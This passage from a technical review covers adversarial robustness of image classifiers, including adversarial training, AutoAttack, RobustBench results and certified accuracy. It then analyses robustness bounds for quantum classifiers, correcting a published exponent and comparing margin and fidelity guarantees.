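The proof also assumes that the data satisfy an isoperimetric inequality, like the one behind the 2018 limit, or are a mixture of distributions that do. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops this assumption and obtains a minimum of √(n/p), which would allow a smooth fit with about 50,000 parameters. Which formula better describes photographs depends on their distribution, which is unknown. According to *Does Order Matter* (2026), later work extended the law to common classification losses.

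### How adversarial training and AutoAttack work

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its average loss, a measure of how wrong its answers are. Adversarial training reduces the average of the worst loss near each image:

minimise over the weights: the average of [the largest loss at x + δ, over all δ no longer than ε].

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so the method of Mądry and colleagues approximates it:

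1. Take a batch of training images and add a small perturbation to each.
2. Change the perturbation in the direction that increases the loss fastest.
3. If it is now longer than ε, shrink it back to the permitted size.
4. Repeat the last two steps several times, then update the weights to reduce the loss on the perturbed images.

Later versions add images from diffusion models to the training set or penalise the difference between the network's outputs on the original and perturbed images.

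A network can do well against the attack it trained on and fail against another. Most benchmarks therefore use AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) lists as APGD-CE, APGD-T, FAB and Square Attack. The first two follow the gradient and adjust their step size automatically. APGD-CE pushes the network towards any wrong answer, while APGD-T targets specific wrong classes. FAB looks for the nearest point on the decision boundary. Square Attack changes random square patches and uses no gradients, so it can still work on a network whose gradients are misleading. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail.

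### The best measured results

RobustBench ranks defended networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed the 20 RobustBench entries for CIFAR-10 with l2 perturbations of up to 0.5. The best entry, a 2024 Wide ResNet by Amini and colleagues, correctly classified 95.51% of unperturbed images and 87.28% of attacked ones. The network that Rony and colleagues trained in 2018 had reached 67.6% on attacked images with the same perturbation limit.

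Most of the gap in accuracy at this length has therefore closed. Mahloujifar and colleagues had estimated a limit of at least 94.2% for classifiers that err on 5% of unperturbed images, close to this network's 4.5%. The gap to that limit is now about 7 percentage points, down from 27. It is about 4 points when measured against the 91.7% estimate, which requires errors on ambiguous images.

Progress has been slower under l-infinity changes of up to eight brightness steps. The best CIFAR-10 network reached 75.28%, up from 66% in 2021. The estimated limits are about 82% and 94%.

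Robust networks are still somewhat less accurate on unperturbed images. The 20 l2 networks trailed ordinary networks of the same or a similar design by 3.5 points on average. The best of them matched its ordinary counterpart, but was 4 points behind the most accurate CIFAR-10 network of any design.

RobustBench has no l2 ranking for ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs in 1,000 classes. Under l-infinity changes of up to four steps, the best ImageNet network reached 62.12% robust accuracy. Bunzel also notes that the newest network in RobustBench dates from 2024, so these rankings may miss recent progress.

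### Certified accuracy

Certified accuracy is the share of images that a network classifies correctly and for which a proof rules out any successful perturbation up to a given size. Lipschitz networks and randomised smoothing are the two leading methods for l2 perturbations, according to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026).

A Lipschitz network consists of layers that never increase the distance between two inputs, so the whole network can't increase it either. The margin between the top two scores therefore directly gives a distance within which the prediction is certified not to change. Brau and colleagues explain that this certification takes only one pass through the network. The difficulty is keeping each layer from shrinking distances too much, since that would also shrink the margins.

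*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses layers that rotate the data, shift parts of it sideways or take absolute values. Its best CIFAR-10 network has 512 million parameters and classifies 92.7% of unperturbed images correctly. The network's certified accuracy is 81.7% at a perturbation length of 0.14, 68.6% at 0.28 and 55.8% at 0.42. On ImageNet, networks with 2 billion parameters reached certified accuracies of 41.2% at 0.14 and 22.4% at 1.0, the best results for Lipschitz networks at those lengths.

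Randomised smoothing works with any classifier. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. If that label has probability p under noise of standard deviation σ, no perturbation shorter than σ · Φ⁻¹(p) can change the result. With σ = 0.5 and p = 99%, this certified distance is 1.16. The proof uses a half-space as the extreme case, as the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality does. Of all regions that contain 99% of the noisy copies, a half-space loses probability fastest when the image moves.

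Since p has to be estimated from samples, the certificate can be wrong, usually with a probability of up to 0.1%. Computing it also takes thousands of passes through the network per image. Even if 10,000 noisy copies all receive the same label, the certified distance at that error rate is only about 3.2σ. More noise raises this limit but makes the copies harder to classify.

Researchers reduce this problem by first removing the noise with a diffusion model. The cleaned images differ slightly from real ones because the model misjudges the noise. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) trains the classifier to tolerate these differences and reports record certified l2 accuracies on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

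At a length of 0.42, the Lipschitz network's certified accuracy is more than 30 percentage points below the best adversarially trained network's accuracy under attack at 0.5. Some of this difference is probably real fragility, and some arises because the proofs underestimate robustness, but the two networks differ too much for this comparison to separate the effects.

### What larger networks and more data add

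Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, fitted formulas for how robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 grows with network size, data and the quality of synthetic images. Against l-infinity changes of up to eight steps, their best network reached 74%, and the formulas predict a plateau near 90%. Human accuracy on the attacked images also seemed to level off near 90%, because some of the images no longer clearly showed the original object. This fits the estimates in which ambiguous images lower the limit, but the prediction extends far beyond the networks they trained and may not hold for l2 perturbations.

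Hu and colleagues studied how certified accuracy in the l2 norm changes with network size. On 400 ImageNet classes, with perturbations of length up to 1.0, making the network four times as wide raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%. Increasing the depth from 8 to 32 layers raised it from 22.4% to 26.2%, but a further increase to 128 layers added less than a percentage point.

On CIFAR-10, quadrupling a network's parameters from 64 million to 256 million lowered its certified accuracy at a perturbation radius of 0.42 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Adding synthetic training images then raised the larger network's accuracy to 54.9%. This supports the idea that robust networks have too little training data, and suggests that extra parameters help mainly when there is enough data.

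### The 2018 limit in current units

Fawzi and colleagues' limit for CIFAR-10 is a perturbation 0.10 times the average image length. Current benchmarks give the perturbation's absolute length, with pixel values between 0 and 1. On that scale, the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 photograph have a mean of about 0.47 and a standard deviation of about 0.25, so a typical photograph has a length of √(3,072 · (0.47² + 0.25²)), or about 30. The limit is therefore a perturbation of length 3.0.

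But DCGAN generators normally produce values between −1 and 1. On this scale mid-grey is zero, so a uniform mid-grey image has a length of zero. A typical photograph has a length of about 28, which makes the limit 2.8. This scale is twice as wide as the one used in the benchmarks, so the limit is 1.4 in their units. The choice of scale does not affect the ratios from 2018, because the limit and the measurements share the same units, but it halves the limit in any comparison with other work.

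To compare current networks with the limit, we need the perturbation length at which an attacker can change a quarter of a network's answers. The following estimates count only images that the network classifies correctly before the attack.

The best RobustBench network has a robust accuracy of 87.28% at a perturbation length of 0.5. A quarter of its correct answers have changed when robust accuracy falls to 71.6%. If accuracy kept falling at the same rate, that would happen at a length of about 1.45. However, accuracy often falls faster at larger perturbations. In tests by Crawford and colleagues, the adversarially trained network's accuracy fell 26 points under l-infinity changes of up to eight steps and another 47 points between eight and sixteen steps. A similar acceleration would put the length for the RobustBench network at about 1.0.

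The other two rows of the table come from linear interpolation between published accuracies. For the network of Mądry and colleagues, these are 87.3% without an attack and 56.1% under an attack of size 0.5.

| Network, on CIFAR-10 photographs | Length that changes a quarter of correct answers | Gap if the limit is 3.0 | Gap if the limit is 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | about 0.35 | 9 | 4 |
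| Hu and colleagues (certified) | at least 0.27 | at most 11 | at most 5 |
| Best on RobustBench | 1.0 to 1.45 | 2 to 3 | 1 to 1.4 |

These are rough estimates, because the limit applies to generated images and the benchmark uses photographs. The true limit for photographs may be considerably higher, so even a network with a gap of 1 might not be as robust as a classifier could be. AutoAttack may also miss some short perturbations, which would make the real gap larger.

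A second estimate avoids the question of units. On photographs, the best current network is about three to four times as robust as the one from Mądry and colleagues. On generated images, the gap for the adversarially trained network was a factor of 50 in 2018. If robustness on generated images has improved as much as on photographs, that gap would now be between about 12 and 18. But the two may not improve at the same rate. In the earlier measurements, adversarial training raised robustness tenfold on generated images but only about four- to sixfold on photographs.

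## Upper bounds for quantum classifiers

The argument of Fawzi and colleagues needs few changes to cover classifiers that take quantum states as input. The measure of distance changes and, more importantly, so does the choice of typical inputs. The upper bound on robustness shrinks exponentially with the size of the system for quantum states drawn completely at random, but the known bound for states that encode images is much less restrictive.

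### Quantum states and the distance between them

A qubit is a physical system that gives either 0 or 1 when someone measures it. We write its state as a|0⟩ + b|1⟩, where a and b are complex numbers called amplitudes. The measurement gives 0 with probability |a|² and 1 with probability |b|². A system of n qubits has one amplitude for each of its N = 2ⁿ basis states, which are the possible strings of n zeros and ones. For 20 qubits, N is about a million.

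A single list of amplitudes describes a pure state. If a source sends |0⟩ nine times out of ten and |1⟩ otherwise, its output is a mixed state. A density matrix, an N by N table of numbers, describes both kinds of state and determines the probability of every outcome of every measurement.

A quantum classifier applies an operation to the state and then measures it. Each measurement gives only one random outcome, so the classifier needs many copies of the same state and returns the most probable label.

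The trace norm measures how far apart two states are. To calculate it, subtract one density matrix from the other and add up the absolute values of the eigenvalues of the result. It ranges from 0 for identical states to 2 for states that a suitable measurement can always tell apart. Half of it is the largest difference that any measurement can show between the two states' outcome probabilities. For pure states, there is a simple formula:

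trace norm = 2 · √(1 − F),

where F, the fidelity, is the squared inner product of the two lists of amplitudes.

A small perturbation therefore changes every outcome probability only slightly. If a classifier with two labels assigns one of them with probability 0.6, an attacker needs a perturbation with a trace norm of at least 0.2 to lower this to 0.5. But the label can flip suddenly. Liu and Wittek (2019) observe in *Vulnerability of quantum classification to adversarial perturbations* that the danger depends on how many inputs lie near the point where the classifier is undecided.

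### Attacks on the state and attacks on the image

To classify an image, a quantum classifier first needs to turn it into a quantum state. Liao and colleagues use product encoding, which gives each pixel its own qubit. A pixel with brightness u between 0 and 1 becomes

cos(πu/2)|0⟩ + sin(πu/2)|1⟩.

A black pixel becomes |0⟩, a white pixel becomes |1⟩, and a mid-grey pixel gives either outcome with equal probability when measured. Brightening one pixel by 0.1 moves the state by 0.31 in trace norm. Changing one pixel from black to white moves the state by 2, the maximum, even if no other pixel changes.

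An attacker can intervene before or after this encoding. If the attacker changes the image before encoding, the encoding and the quantum classifier together act as a classifier of images, so the limit of Fawzi and colleagues applies unchanged. The perturbation is still measured by an ordinary distance between images. *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Quantum Classifiers* (Dowling, West and colleagues, 2024) studies this kind of attack.

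If the state travels through a quantum network, an attacker can change the state itself. *Trustworthy Quantum Machine Learning* (2025) defines an attack as such a change, with a limit on the distance between the original and perturbed states. *Verifying Adversarial Robustness in Quantum Machine Learning* (2026) likewise calls a classifier robust at a state if it gives every sufficiently close state the same label. An attacker who can change the state has more options than one who can change only the image, because most quantum states do not encode any image.

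One such attack replaces some of the genuine copies with a state that a noiseless classifier assigns to the wrong label with certainty. Liao and colleagues propose producing this state by running the classifier backwards from that label. If the classifier gives genuine copies the correct label with probability 0.9, the attacker must replace more than 44% of them to bring the average probability of the correct label below one half. If that probability is 0.6, replacing just over a sixth is enough.

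The upper bounds below concern attacks on the state. They assume the attacker knows the classifier completely and looks for the smallest perturbation that works.

### The limit for random states

A Haar-random state is a pure state drawn uniformly from all pure states of its dimension. Applying a random unitary to a fixed starting state produces one. A unitary is a matrix that represents a reversible quantum operation and keeps total probability equal to 1.

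Haar-random states of many qubits give almost the same outcome probabilities under any single measurement. If we measure the first qubit of a random 20-qubit state, the probability of getting 0 typically differs from one half by only about 0.0005. A classifier that relies on this measurement therefore assigns nearly equal probabilities to both classes for almost every such input. *Towards quantum enhanced adversarial robustness in machine learning* (West, Tsang and colleagues, 2023) compares this to random points on a high-dimensional sphere, nearly all of which lie close to any given equator.

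Liu and Wittek turned this into a limit for every classifier. They work with the unitaries that prepare the states and use the Hilbert–Schmidt distance, which is the Euclidean distance between two matrices when we treat their entries as long lists of numbers. Suppose a classifier errs on a share μ of the random inputs, and we want at most a share R to lie within a distance ε of an error. Then ε must satisfy

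ε² < (4/N) · ln(2 / (μ(1 − R))).

The proof enlarges the set of errors twice, as in the general argument of Mahloujifar and colleagues. The total distance is the sum of the two enlargements, but Liu and Wittek add the squares of the enlargements, which makes their limit on ε slightly too low. Liao and colleagues add the distances, which raises the limit by a factor of at most √2. For a 1% error rate and R = 50%, the corrected limit is 6.5/√N. With 20 qubits the limit is 0.006, while two random unitaries are typically about 1,450 apart.

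The result requires a known set of errors, and so a correct label for every possible quantum state. Liao and colleagues remove this requirement in their Theorem 1, which concerns changes of label. Suppose no class holds more than a share 1 − η of the random inputs, and an attacker should be able to change the label on at most a share 1 − γ. Then

ε ≤ (2/√N) · λ, where λ = √ln(2√2/η) + √ln(2√2/γ).

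The proof starts with a class, or a union of classes, that contains between η/2 and one half of the inputs. Enlarging this set twice covers all but a share γ/2 of the space. Enlarging its complement, which already contains at least half of the space, also covers all but γ/2. At least a share 1 − γ of the inputs therefore lies in both enlarged sets, and each of these inputs has a differently labelled neighbour within ε.

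For two equal classes and a quarter of the inputs, η is 0.5, γ is 0.75 and λ is 2.47. The limit is then 4.9/√N, or about 0.005 for 20 qubits.

A perturbation that fools one classifier can also fool others. *Universal Adversarial Examples and Perturbations for Quantum Classifiers* (Gong and Deng, 2021) extends the theorem to k classifiers by replacing the 2 inside the logarithm with 2k. If each classifier has an error rate of 1% and the goal is to fool them on half of the inputs, the bound on the distance needed is only about a sixth larger for eight classifiers at once than for one.

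### Checking the exponent

These theorems bound the distance between unitaries by a quantity proportional to 1/√N, or 2^(−n/2). To find how far an attacker must move a state, we have to convert this bound into a distance between states. Liao et al. do this in Corollary 1 and obtain a trace norm of at most 4λ/N, which is proportional to 2^(−n). West et al. and Dowling et al. repeat this rate.

The conversion relies on an inequality from Liu and Wittek. In the notation of Corollary 1, it requires the distance between two unitaries to be at least √N/2 times the trace-norm distance between the states they produce. This is false for some pairs. Suppose one unitary leaves every state unchanged and the other swaps the first two basis states, with a change of sign that does not affect the probabilities. Applied to the first basis state, they produce states that are as far apart as possible, with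 a trace-norm distance of 2. The unitaries differ in only four entries and are also 2 apart, but for 10 qubits the inequality would require them to be at least 32 apart.

The error in Liu and Wittek's proof comes from treating one basis state as typical. The squared distance between two unitaries is a sum over all N basis states, where each term measures how differently the unitaries move that state. The proof replaces every term with the smallest one, which is valid, but then replaces the smallest with the term for the state of interest, which may be larger. The inequality would hold if the unitaries differed equally on every basis state, but an attacker only needs to move one.

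The correct relation is that the trace-norm distance between the states is at most twice the distance between the unitaries. Combining this with Theorem 1 gives a limit of 4λ/√N, which is proportional to 2^(−n/2).

A simple classifier confirms that the faster rate is wrong. It measures the first qubit and outputs "yes" if 0 is more likely than 1. To change the output, an attacker has to reduce the difference between the two probabilities to zero, which requires changing the state by at least that difference in trace norm. For Haar-random states, the difference is roughly normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1/√N, so its absolute value is below 0.32/√N for a quarter of the inputs. The table compares 0.32/√N with the two limits for a quarter of the inputs and two equal classes.

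| Qubits | Limit in Corollary 1 | Corrected limit | First-qubit classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0096 | 0.31 | 0.0100 |
| 20 | 0.0000094 | 0.0096 | 0.00031 |
| 30 | 0.0000000092 | 0.00030 | 0.0000097 |

At 30 qubits, the classifier is about 1,000 times as robust as Corollary 1 allows, but it stays well below the corrected limit.

Another classifier outputs "yes" if the probability of one particular basis state is above a threshold that splits the random inputs in half. If the perturbed state must be pure, as Theorem 1 assumes, the robustness at the 25th percentile is about 0.30/√N, nearly the same as before. An attacker who may also use mixed states needs a much smaller perturbation, because mixing in a share of order 1/N of the chosen basis state lifts any input that was below the threshold above it. The first-qubit classifier does not have this weakness, because its minimum perturbation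 holds for mixed states too.

Robustness on Haar-random states therefore still falls exponentially with the number of qubits, but the exponent is half the published one. Adding 20 qubits lowers the limit by a factor of about 1,000 instead of a million.

The correction also weakens a claim about security. Liu and Wittek consider a user who orders quantum states from an untrusted supplier and tests some copies for tampering. They conclude that the test needs at least about N⁴ copies, because it must detect fidelity differences of order 1/N². With the corrected inequality, the differences are of order 1/N, and the same argument gives about N² copies. For 20 qubits this is 10¹² instead of 10²⁴, which is still far too many to be practical.

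### Why random states are a poor model of images

The product encoding of a 784-pixel image depends on 784 numbers, while a general state of 784 qubits has 2⁷⁸⁴ amplitudes. The probability that a Haar-random state encodes an image is zero. A theorem about nearly all random states can therefore hold without applying to any encoded image.

Liao and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier for handwritten zeros and ones. If the classifier puts every state that does not encode a zero or a one into a third class, that class has probability 1, so η is zero and Theorem 1 gives no limit. If it instead divides all possible states evenly between "zero" and "one", the theorem gives an exponentially small limit, but only for random states, so it does not give the probability that an attacker can change the label of an actual digit.

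Later work largely accepts this objection. *Adversarial Robustness of Partitioned Quantum Classifiers* (2025) makes the Haar-random assumption for one of its theorems but calls it a simplification that may give overly pessimistic results. West and colleagues note that the encoded states of meaningful inputs need not show concentration of measure.

### The limit for states that encode generated images

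Liao and colleagues model realistic inputs with an image generator, as Fawzi and colleagues do, and then use product encoding to turn each generated image into a quantum state. The image generator and the encoding together form a generator of quantum states, whose modulus of continuity ω is measured in trace norm.

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality applies to the latent vectors as before, so the simpler form of the classical bound carries over if no class holds more than half of the probability. If an attacker with perturbations of size ε is to change the label on at most a share 1 − γ of the inputs, that bound requires √(π/2) · exp(−ω⁻¹(ε)²/2) to be at least γ. Taking logarithms gives ω⁻¹(ε)² ≤ ln(π/(2γ²)), and applying ω to both sides gives Theorem 2:

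ε ≤ ω(√ln(π/(2γ²))).

For a quarter of the inputs, the argument of ω is a latent distance of 1.01. The upper bound on robustness is the greatest distance that a latent step of this length can move the encoded state. As in the classical case, the bound also applies to attackers who are allowed to use states that do not encode a generated image.

The bound now depends on ω, which combines the smoothness of the image generator with the effect of the encoding. Proposition 1 of Liao and colleagues relates ω to ω₁, the largest change in the image that a step of a given length in latent space can cause, measured by the l1 norm (the sum of the absolute changes of all the pixels).

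The derivation starts from two images whose pixels differ by δ₁, δ₂ and so on. In product encoding, the fidelity of the whole state is the product of the fidelities of the individual qubits, so

trace norm = 2 · √(1 − cos²(πδ₁/2) · cos²(πδ₂/2) · …).

For a given summed change S, this distance is smallest when every pixel changes by the same amount, S/n. With two pixels, for example, changing one of them by 0.2 moves the state by 0.62, but changing both by 0.1 moves it by only 0.44. The trace norm is therefore at least

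2 · √(1 − cos²ⁿ(πS/(2n))).

Some latent step of length τ produces a summed change of ω₁(τ), if ω₁ is no larger than it has to be. The modulus for states must be large enough to cover this step, and so

ω(τ) ≥ √(1 − cos²ⁿ(π · ω₁(τ)/(2n))).

This is the proposition as published. Its final formula omits a factor of 2 that appears in the proof, so it is correct but lower than it needs to be. When n is large compared with S², the published expression is close to πS/(2√n), and including the factor of 2 makes it close to πS/√n. Both fall as 1/√n if the summed change stays the same.

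### A bound on the bound

Robustness is at most ω, and Proposition 1 gives a lower bound on ω. The upper bound in Theorem 2 therefore cannot fall below order 1/√n, so it gives no reason to expect the exponential fragility of random states. But a high upper bound does not show that any classifier is robust.

The proposition also doesn't show that the limit falls as 1/√n, because ω may be much larger than the value the proposition gives. Suppose a latent step changes only ten pixels, from black to white. The summed change is 10, and the trace norm is 2 whether the image has 100 pixels or a million. Liao and colleagues describe robustness as decreasing as 1/√n, and West and colleagues give the same rate for the necessary perturbation. Strictly, this is the rate at which the lowest possible value of the limit falls, assuming a fixed summed change.

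### A worked example with 784 pixels

MNIST digits have 28 by 28 pixels, so product encoding needs 784 qubits. The average pixel value is about 0.13, so the pixel values of a typical digit add up to about 100.

Suppose a latent step of 1.01 can change the image's summed brightness by at most 10, which is about a tenth of a digit's total, or 0.013 per pixel if spread evenly. The angle π · 10/(2 · 784) is 0.0200, and its cosine raised to the power 1,568 is 0.73. The published formula then gives √(1 − 0.73) = 0.52. The factor of 2 raises this to 1.04, so the limit for a quarter of the images is at least that large, on a scale with a maximum of 2. For Haar-random states of 784 qubits, the corrected limit is about 10⁻¹¹⁷.

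If the same latent step can change the image by 50, the cosine term is 0.0004. The published formula then gives 0.9998, and the version with the factor of 2 gives 1.9996. Since no two states are more than 2 apart, the theorem puts practically no limit on robustness in this case.

Which of these cases is closer to reality depends on the generator, and Liao and colleagues give no measured value of ω₁. The limit also depends on the form of the theorem. With the general formula of Fawzi and colleagues, a latent step of only 0.158 is enough to reach a quarter of the inputs when there are ten equal classes. If the generator's largest movement is proportional to the length of the step, a movement of 10 over 1.01 becomes 1.6 over 0.158. The value from the proposition, including the factor of 2, then drops from 1.04 to 0.18. A limit of this size could be informative if the true ω is close to it.

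### What stays fixed as images grow

The 1/√n rate assumes that the summed pixel change does not grow with the number of pixels, which is an unusual assumption for images. In Shafahi and colleagues' thought experiment, replacing each pixel with a two-by-two block quadruples the summed change between two images. The table shows the value from Proposition 1, including the factor of 2, for a summed change that stays constant and for one that grows with the number of pixels.

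| Pixels | Summed change stays at 10 | Change per pixel stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| 784 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| 3,136 | 0.55 | 1.69 |
| 12,544 | 0.28 | 1.99 |

With a fixed change per pixel, the value rises towards the maximum instead of falling. Dowling and colleagues find the same effect in a similar encoding. If each of n pixels changes by a small amount ε, the state moves by about 2√n · ε, so the same visible change moves the state further when the image is larger.

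The l2 norm gives a simpler picture. If the pixel changes have a Euclidean length D, the trace norm is at least

2 · √(1 − exp(−π²D²/4)),

and it is close to this value when every single change is small. The number of pixels does not appear. A summed change of 10 has a length of 0.36 when spread evenly over 784 pixels but only 0.09 over 12,544 pixels, which is why the first column of the table falls. The decline comes from holding the l1 norm fixed while the l2 norm shrinks. For a generator whose largest movement in l2 norm stays the same as images grow, the limit would not have to fall at all.

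Liao and colleagues also consider replacing each qubit with a d-level system. The value in the proposition then grows roughly as √(d/n), and they conclude that more levels make the classifier slightly less vulnerable. In the 784-pixel example, going from two levels to three raises the value from 1.04 to 1.37. But the image changes by the same amount in both cases, and only the distance between the encoded states is larger. The extra levels could make an attack on the state harder, but they do not raise the limit for an attacker who changes the image before encoding.

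Theorem 2 holds for any encoding, and Liao and colleagues left open whether another encoding would give a better rate. Amplitude encoding scales the pixel values so that their squares add up to 1, then stores them as the amplitudes of a single state, which fits 784 pixels into 10 qubits. Dowling and colleagues calculate that, under this encoding, a given relative change to the image moves the state by the same amount regardless of the number of pixels. For example, a perturbation orthogonal to the image and with a tenth of its norm moves the state by 0.20 in trace norm.

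## What the classical gap implies for the quantum bounds

Liao and colleagues expect quantum classifiers to fall short of the upper bound for encoded images, as classical networks fell short of theirs. They argue that a classifier reaches the bound only if its boundaries are flat in latent space, and that the nonlinear generator and encoding will usually curve them, even though the circuit is linear. This makes a shortfall likely but doesn't determine its size.

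### Whether a quantum classifier can reach the bound

The first step of the argument slightly overstates how tight the bound is. Theorem 2 uses the simpler form of the classical formula, which even a flat boundary does not attain. For a quarter of the inputs, the theorem allows a latent distance of 1.01, while a flat boundary between two equally likely classes achieves 0.319. If the largest change in the generator's output is proportional to the length of the latent step, the best possible classifier reaches about a third of the published bound.

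The second step is correct, but linearity in the state says little about the shape of the boundaries in pixel space. Suppose a classifier measures every qubit and answers "even" or "odd", depending on which is the more probable parity for the number of ones. Under product encoding, the difference between the two probabilities is

cos(πu₁) · cos(πu₂) · … · cos(πuₙ),

where the u's are the pixel values. The answer flips whenever a single pixel crosses mid-grey, so the classifier divides the space of images into a checkerboard with 2ⁿ cells. Its boundary in the space of density matrices is nevertheless flat. A classifier that measures only the first qubit is equally linear and has a single flat boundary in pixel space, at u₁ = 0.5.

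Curved decision boundaries also don't necessarily reduce robustness much. In the classical measurements, the excess decision boundary in latent space accounted for a factor of only 2.4 to 6.4 of the gap. Nonlinearity alone is therefore a weak reason to expect a quantum classifier to fall short of its bound by a factor of 100.

### What a slowly falling bound shows

Liao and colleagues conclude that quantum models can be useful for real-world classification, because the robustness bound for encoded images falls far more slowly than the bound for random states. They also warn that the bound is usually not tight, so the actual robustness could be lower. This warning matters more than their conclusion, because a classifier's robustness can be far below the bound.

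The classical bound did not predict the networks' low robustness on generated CIFAR-10 images or the tenfold difference between the networks. Liao and colleagues also make a narrower, well-supported claim that classifiers of encoded images are not guaranteed to become exponentially more vulnerable as the number of qubits grows.

The size of the classical gap does not carry over to quantum classifiers, partly because the l2 norm of an image perturbation and the trace norm of the resulting change in the quantum state do not grow in proportion. For example, two evenly spread perturbations of a 784-pixel image with l2 lengths of 0.05 and 5 differ by a factor of 100, but after product encoding they move the state by 0.16 and 2.0 in trace norm, a factor of only 13. A different encoding would give a different ratio. The most important difference, however, is between the classifiers themselves.

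### A guaranteed minimum

The margin m of an input is the difference between its two highest class probabilities. If an attacker changes the state by T in trace norm, no outcome probability can change by more than T/2. The predicted class loses at most T/2 and any other class gains at most T/2, so the margin shrinks by at most T. The predicted class therefore cannot change unless T is at least m.

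*Optimal Provable Robustness of Quantum Classification via Quantum Hypothesis Testing* (Weber, Liu and colleagues, 2020) proves this for any number of classes. Dowling and colleagues prove the two-class version and show that it also holds for noisy circuits. In some cases the guarantee is exact: if a classifier measures a single qubit, an attacker who may use mixed states can change its answer with a perturbation whose trace norm is exactly m.

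Ordinary neural networks have no comparable guarantee, because a network can assign a probability close to 1 to one class and still switch to another after a tiny perturbation. Lipschitz networks have such a guarantee only because their layers are specially designed. Every quantum classifier has one with respect to the trace norm.

For product encoding, the guarantee also covers attacks on the image. If the pixels change by δ₁, δ₂ and so on, and D is the l2 length of the whole change, then

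T = 2 · √(1 − cos²(πδ₁/2) · cos²(πδ₂/2) · …) ≤ 2 · √(sin²(πδ₁/2) + sin²(πδ₂/2) + …) ≤ πD.

The first inequality holds because a product of numbers of the form 1 − a, with each a between 0 and 1, is at least 1 minus the sum of the a's. The second holds because the sine of an angle is never larger than the angle. Since T must be at least m, D must be at least m/π.

With m = 0.2, the pixel change must have a length of at least 0.064, about 0.7% of the length of a typical MNIST digit (9.4). Spread evenly over 784 pixels, this is about half a brightness step per pixel on the 0 to 255 scale. The strongest attacks on an ordinary Wide ResNet needed median lengths of 0.09 to 0.13 on CIFAR-10 photographs. The data sets differ, but a guarantee of 0.064 would not make a classifier robust by classical standards.

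The margin also limits the gap between the bound and the actual robustness. No two states are more than 2 apart, so a useful upper bound is at most 2. If a quantum classifier's robustness at the 25th percentile were 500 times smaller than the bound, a quarter of its inputs would have robustness, and therefore margins, of at most 0.004. If at least three quarters of the inputs had margins of 0.2 or more, the gap at that percentile could not exceed a factor of 10. Measuring a quantum classifier's margins is therefore more informative than relying on the classical ratios.

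### Why margins may shrink as circuits grow

The guarantee is only as large as the margin, and large circuits tend to have small margins. Dowling and colleagues note that the outputs of large circuits generally concentrate around zero, as they do for Haar-random states.

Measurements that combine many qubits can have the same problem even on encoded images. In the parity example, a nearly black pixel with a brightness of 0.14 multiplies the margin by about 0.9, and a hundred such pixels reduce it to less than 0.00005.

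Noise also shrinks margins. If it replaces the state with a completely random one with probability q, it multiplies the margin of a balanced two-class classifier by 1 − q. It shrinks the distances between states by the same factor, so changing the classification takes the same input perturbation as before. But someone who measures the smaller margin without knowing q can guarantee robustness only against smaller perturbations.

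Small margins also take many runs to measure. The error in an estimated margin is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of runs, so it takes about 100 runs to place a margin of 0.2 two standard errors above zero, and about 4 million to do the same for a margin of 0.001.

Training can counteract the shrinkage on the data that matter. Dowling and colleagues use a generalisation result under which a circuit's average loss on new data will probably be close to its training loss if the number of training examples is large compared with the number of trainable gates. For a two-class circuit whose average margin exceeds 0.5, with margins for wrong answers counted as negative, they conclude that an attacker would need a perturbation with a trace norm of at least 0.25.

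An average margin of 0.5 guarantees a margin above 0.25 for only about a third of the inputs. If a third had a margin of 1 and the rest had a margin of 0.25, the average would still be 0.5. To guarantee a margin above 0.25 for three quarters of the inputs, the average would have to exceed 0.81.

### More from the same probabilities

The margin argument assumes the worst possible measurement, even if that measurement could not have produced the observed probabilities. Weber and colleagues obtain a better guarantee by treating the classifier as a statistical test for distinguishing the original state from the perturbed one.

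Suppose the classifier gives the original state its predicted label with probability 0.9. If we use it to test whether a state has been perturbed, counting any other label as a detection, its false-alarm rate is 0.1. Quantum theory determines how often the best test with that false-alarm rate would miss the perturbed state. If the best test misses it more than half the time, the classifier must also give it the original label more than half the time, so the prediction does not change.

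For two classes, the condition takes a simple form in terms of the fidelity F between the two states. If the predicted class has probability p, the answer cannot change as long as

F > 1/2 + √(p(1 − p)).

With p = 0.9, the fidelity must stay above 0.8. The table compares the two guarantees for pure states, and its pixel columns assume product encoding.

| Probability of predicted class | Trace norm, from margin | Trace norm, from fidelity | Pixel l2 length, from margin | Pixel l2 length, from fidelity |
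|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.064 | 0.064 |
| 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.27 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 0.32 | 0.50 |

The improvement is considerable for confident predictions and negligible for uncertain ones. Even complete certainty guarantees a pixel length of only 0.5, because changing one pixel by that amount can flip the answer of some classifiers.

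Weber and colleagues prove that their condition is optimal for two classes. This means that if a perturbed state violates it, some classifier with the same probabilities on the original input would change its answer, though the classifier in use might not. They leave open whether the condition is also optimal for more than two classes.

Guan, Fang and Ying (2020), in *Robustness Verification of Quantum Classifiers*, give a fidelity bound that is stronger in some of those cases. If p₁ and p₂ are the two highest class probabilities, the answer cannot change as long as

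1 − F < ½ · (√p₁ − √p₂)².

This holds because measuring two states never makes them easier to distinguish, so the outcome probabilities must be at least as similar as the states. The right-hand side is the smallest loss of similarity that can make the two leading classes equally probable. With two classes, the condition is the same as before. With probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1 and the rest spread over other classes, it guarantees robustness up to a trace norm of 0.33 for pure states, compared with 0.26 from the closed formula of Weber and colleagues and 0.20 from the margin.

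### Using knowledge of the circuit

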